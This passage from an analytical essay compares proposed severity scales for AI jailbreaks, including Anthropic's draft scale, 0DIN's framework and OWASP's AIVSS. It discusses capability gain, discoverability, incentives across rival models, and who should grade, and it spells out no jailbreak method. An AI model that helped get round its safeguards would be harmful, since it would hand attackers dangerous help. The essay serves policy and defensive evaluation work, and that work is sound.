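Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, the developer can't fix it soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known one. A company therefore can't lower an embarrassing score after calculating it, although it can still argue for low scores on the individual axes.

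Anthropic illustrates the scale with the log4shell flaw. If a jailbroken model had discovered it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because it would have given an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. A jailbreak that leads a model to find log4shell today is level 0, since every scanner detects the flaw. The jailbreak's rating changes even though the model does the same thing in both cases, whereas log4shell's CVSS base score is still 10.

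The same reasoning would probably put the Amazon technique at level 0. Other models could do the same work, so the scoring would stop at the first axis, even though the technique was easy to use and anyone could find it after the press coverage. The principle is sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little to make anyone less safe, though a company invites suspicion when it proposes a scale on which its own most damaging incident scores so low.

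Anthropic planned to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. It promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cripple a power grid or banks. It also promised to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In addition, it agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

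### Other scales

0DIN was rating jailbreaks before Anthropic published its draft. 0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework considers how many developers and models a technique affects, how many forbidden subjects it works for, and how complete the answers are. The second factor resembles breadth in Anthropic's draft. But 0DIN rates a technique as more serious if it works on more companies' models, while Anthropic rates a jailbreak as less serious if other models provide the same help.

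Each approach suits its purpose. 0DIN buys jailbreaks that affect many developers, and a technique that works on all their models is a bigger discovery than one that works on a single model. Anthropic wants to know how much worse off the world is when one of its models fails. A technique that gets the same mediocre hacking advice from every model could therefore score well on 0DIN's scale and get level 0 on Anthropic's.

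OWASP is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP is the natural organization to host a jailbreak scale too. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies.

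In November 2026 the industry's Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's backing matters because a scale can become a shared standard only if competitors use it, and Anthropic's first draft came from a group assembled around its own programme.

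### Severity that depends on rivals

A CVSS base score describes a flaw and stays the same until someone learns more about that flaw. A CJS level instead describes the gap between a jailbroken model and everything else an attacker could use, so it can fall when a competitor releases a new model, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. A CJS level therefore means little without a date, and a developer would have to review old ratings whenever the alternatives improved.

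This corrects one of the main faults of CVSS, that it leaves out circumstances, but it creates another problem. Suppose five companies' models would all give the same dangerous help once jailbroken. If jailbroken models count among attackers' existing tools, each company can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak at 0. Each rating is correct in a narrow sense, because fixing one model would leave attackers with the other four. Fixing all five would deprive attackers of the help entirely, but none of the ratings reflects that, so no company has a reason to fix its model first.

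FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 cheap to jailbreak, and gave *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". On a scale like Anthropic's, such a model lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in every model of similar ability. Weakly guarded open-weight models lower it permanently, since nobody can recall the copies. A scale could deal with this by rating the harm the output could do separately from how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. The industry would then be able to see which problems it needs to fix together, as well as which company's problem is most urgent.

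Because discoverability counts toward the score, a jailbreak scores higher if its finder posts it on X than if they report it privately. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, because a public technique is more likely to be in use. But the score would be a bad basis for paying bounties or judging a finder's skill, because it would reward publishing early.

The scale also leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Companies that use the models would have to adjust the rating for this themselves, and their record with CVSS suggests that most won't. But the developer of a hosted model can see whether people are using a jailbreak, which software makers usually can't do for flaws in their products. Anthropic keeps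 Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. Evidence of actual use would improve a severity rating, just as predictions of exploitation improved on CVSS.

### Who does the grading

Software makers already score their own flaws sometimes, but self-assigned ratings are harder to check for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Anyone with a copy of a program can usually test whether a reported flaw is as serious as the maker says. To check a CJS level, an outsider needs the working prompt, access to the model as it was when the jailbreak worked, and enough expertise to compare the answers with what other tools provide. The developer may be the only party with all three.

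Self-grading could do the most damage on capability gain, because a score of 0 there ends the process. A company that wanted a low rating could compare its model with very capable alternatives or test the jailbreak only on easy problems. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison in June, which lets others repeat part of the test, but it didn't publish the Amazon report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings, which suggests that such disagreements will be common.

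A severity scale run jointly by several companies only partly addresses the conflict of interest. Because they compete, the companies have some reason to expose each other's failures, but they all benefit if jailbreaks look minor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan a new safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. If that body or the Frontier Model Forum takes charge of severity ratings, the companies whose models are jailbroken will still set the standard for how serious each jailbreak is.

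Leaving the grading to the government also has drawbacks. When officials issued the June order, they did not explain their judgement of severity in the letter, so neither Anthropic nor outside experts could say where it went wrong. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they disagreed mainly about capability gain, which they could have tested. CAISI has the skills to run such tests and has already examined Fable's safeguards, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls. That is a reason to use an independent grader, such as the clearing house Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, provided it can test rival models as well as the one in the jailbreak report.
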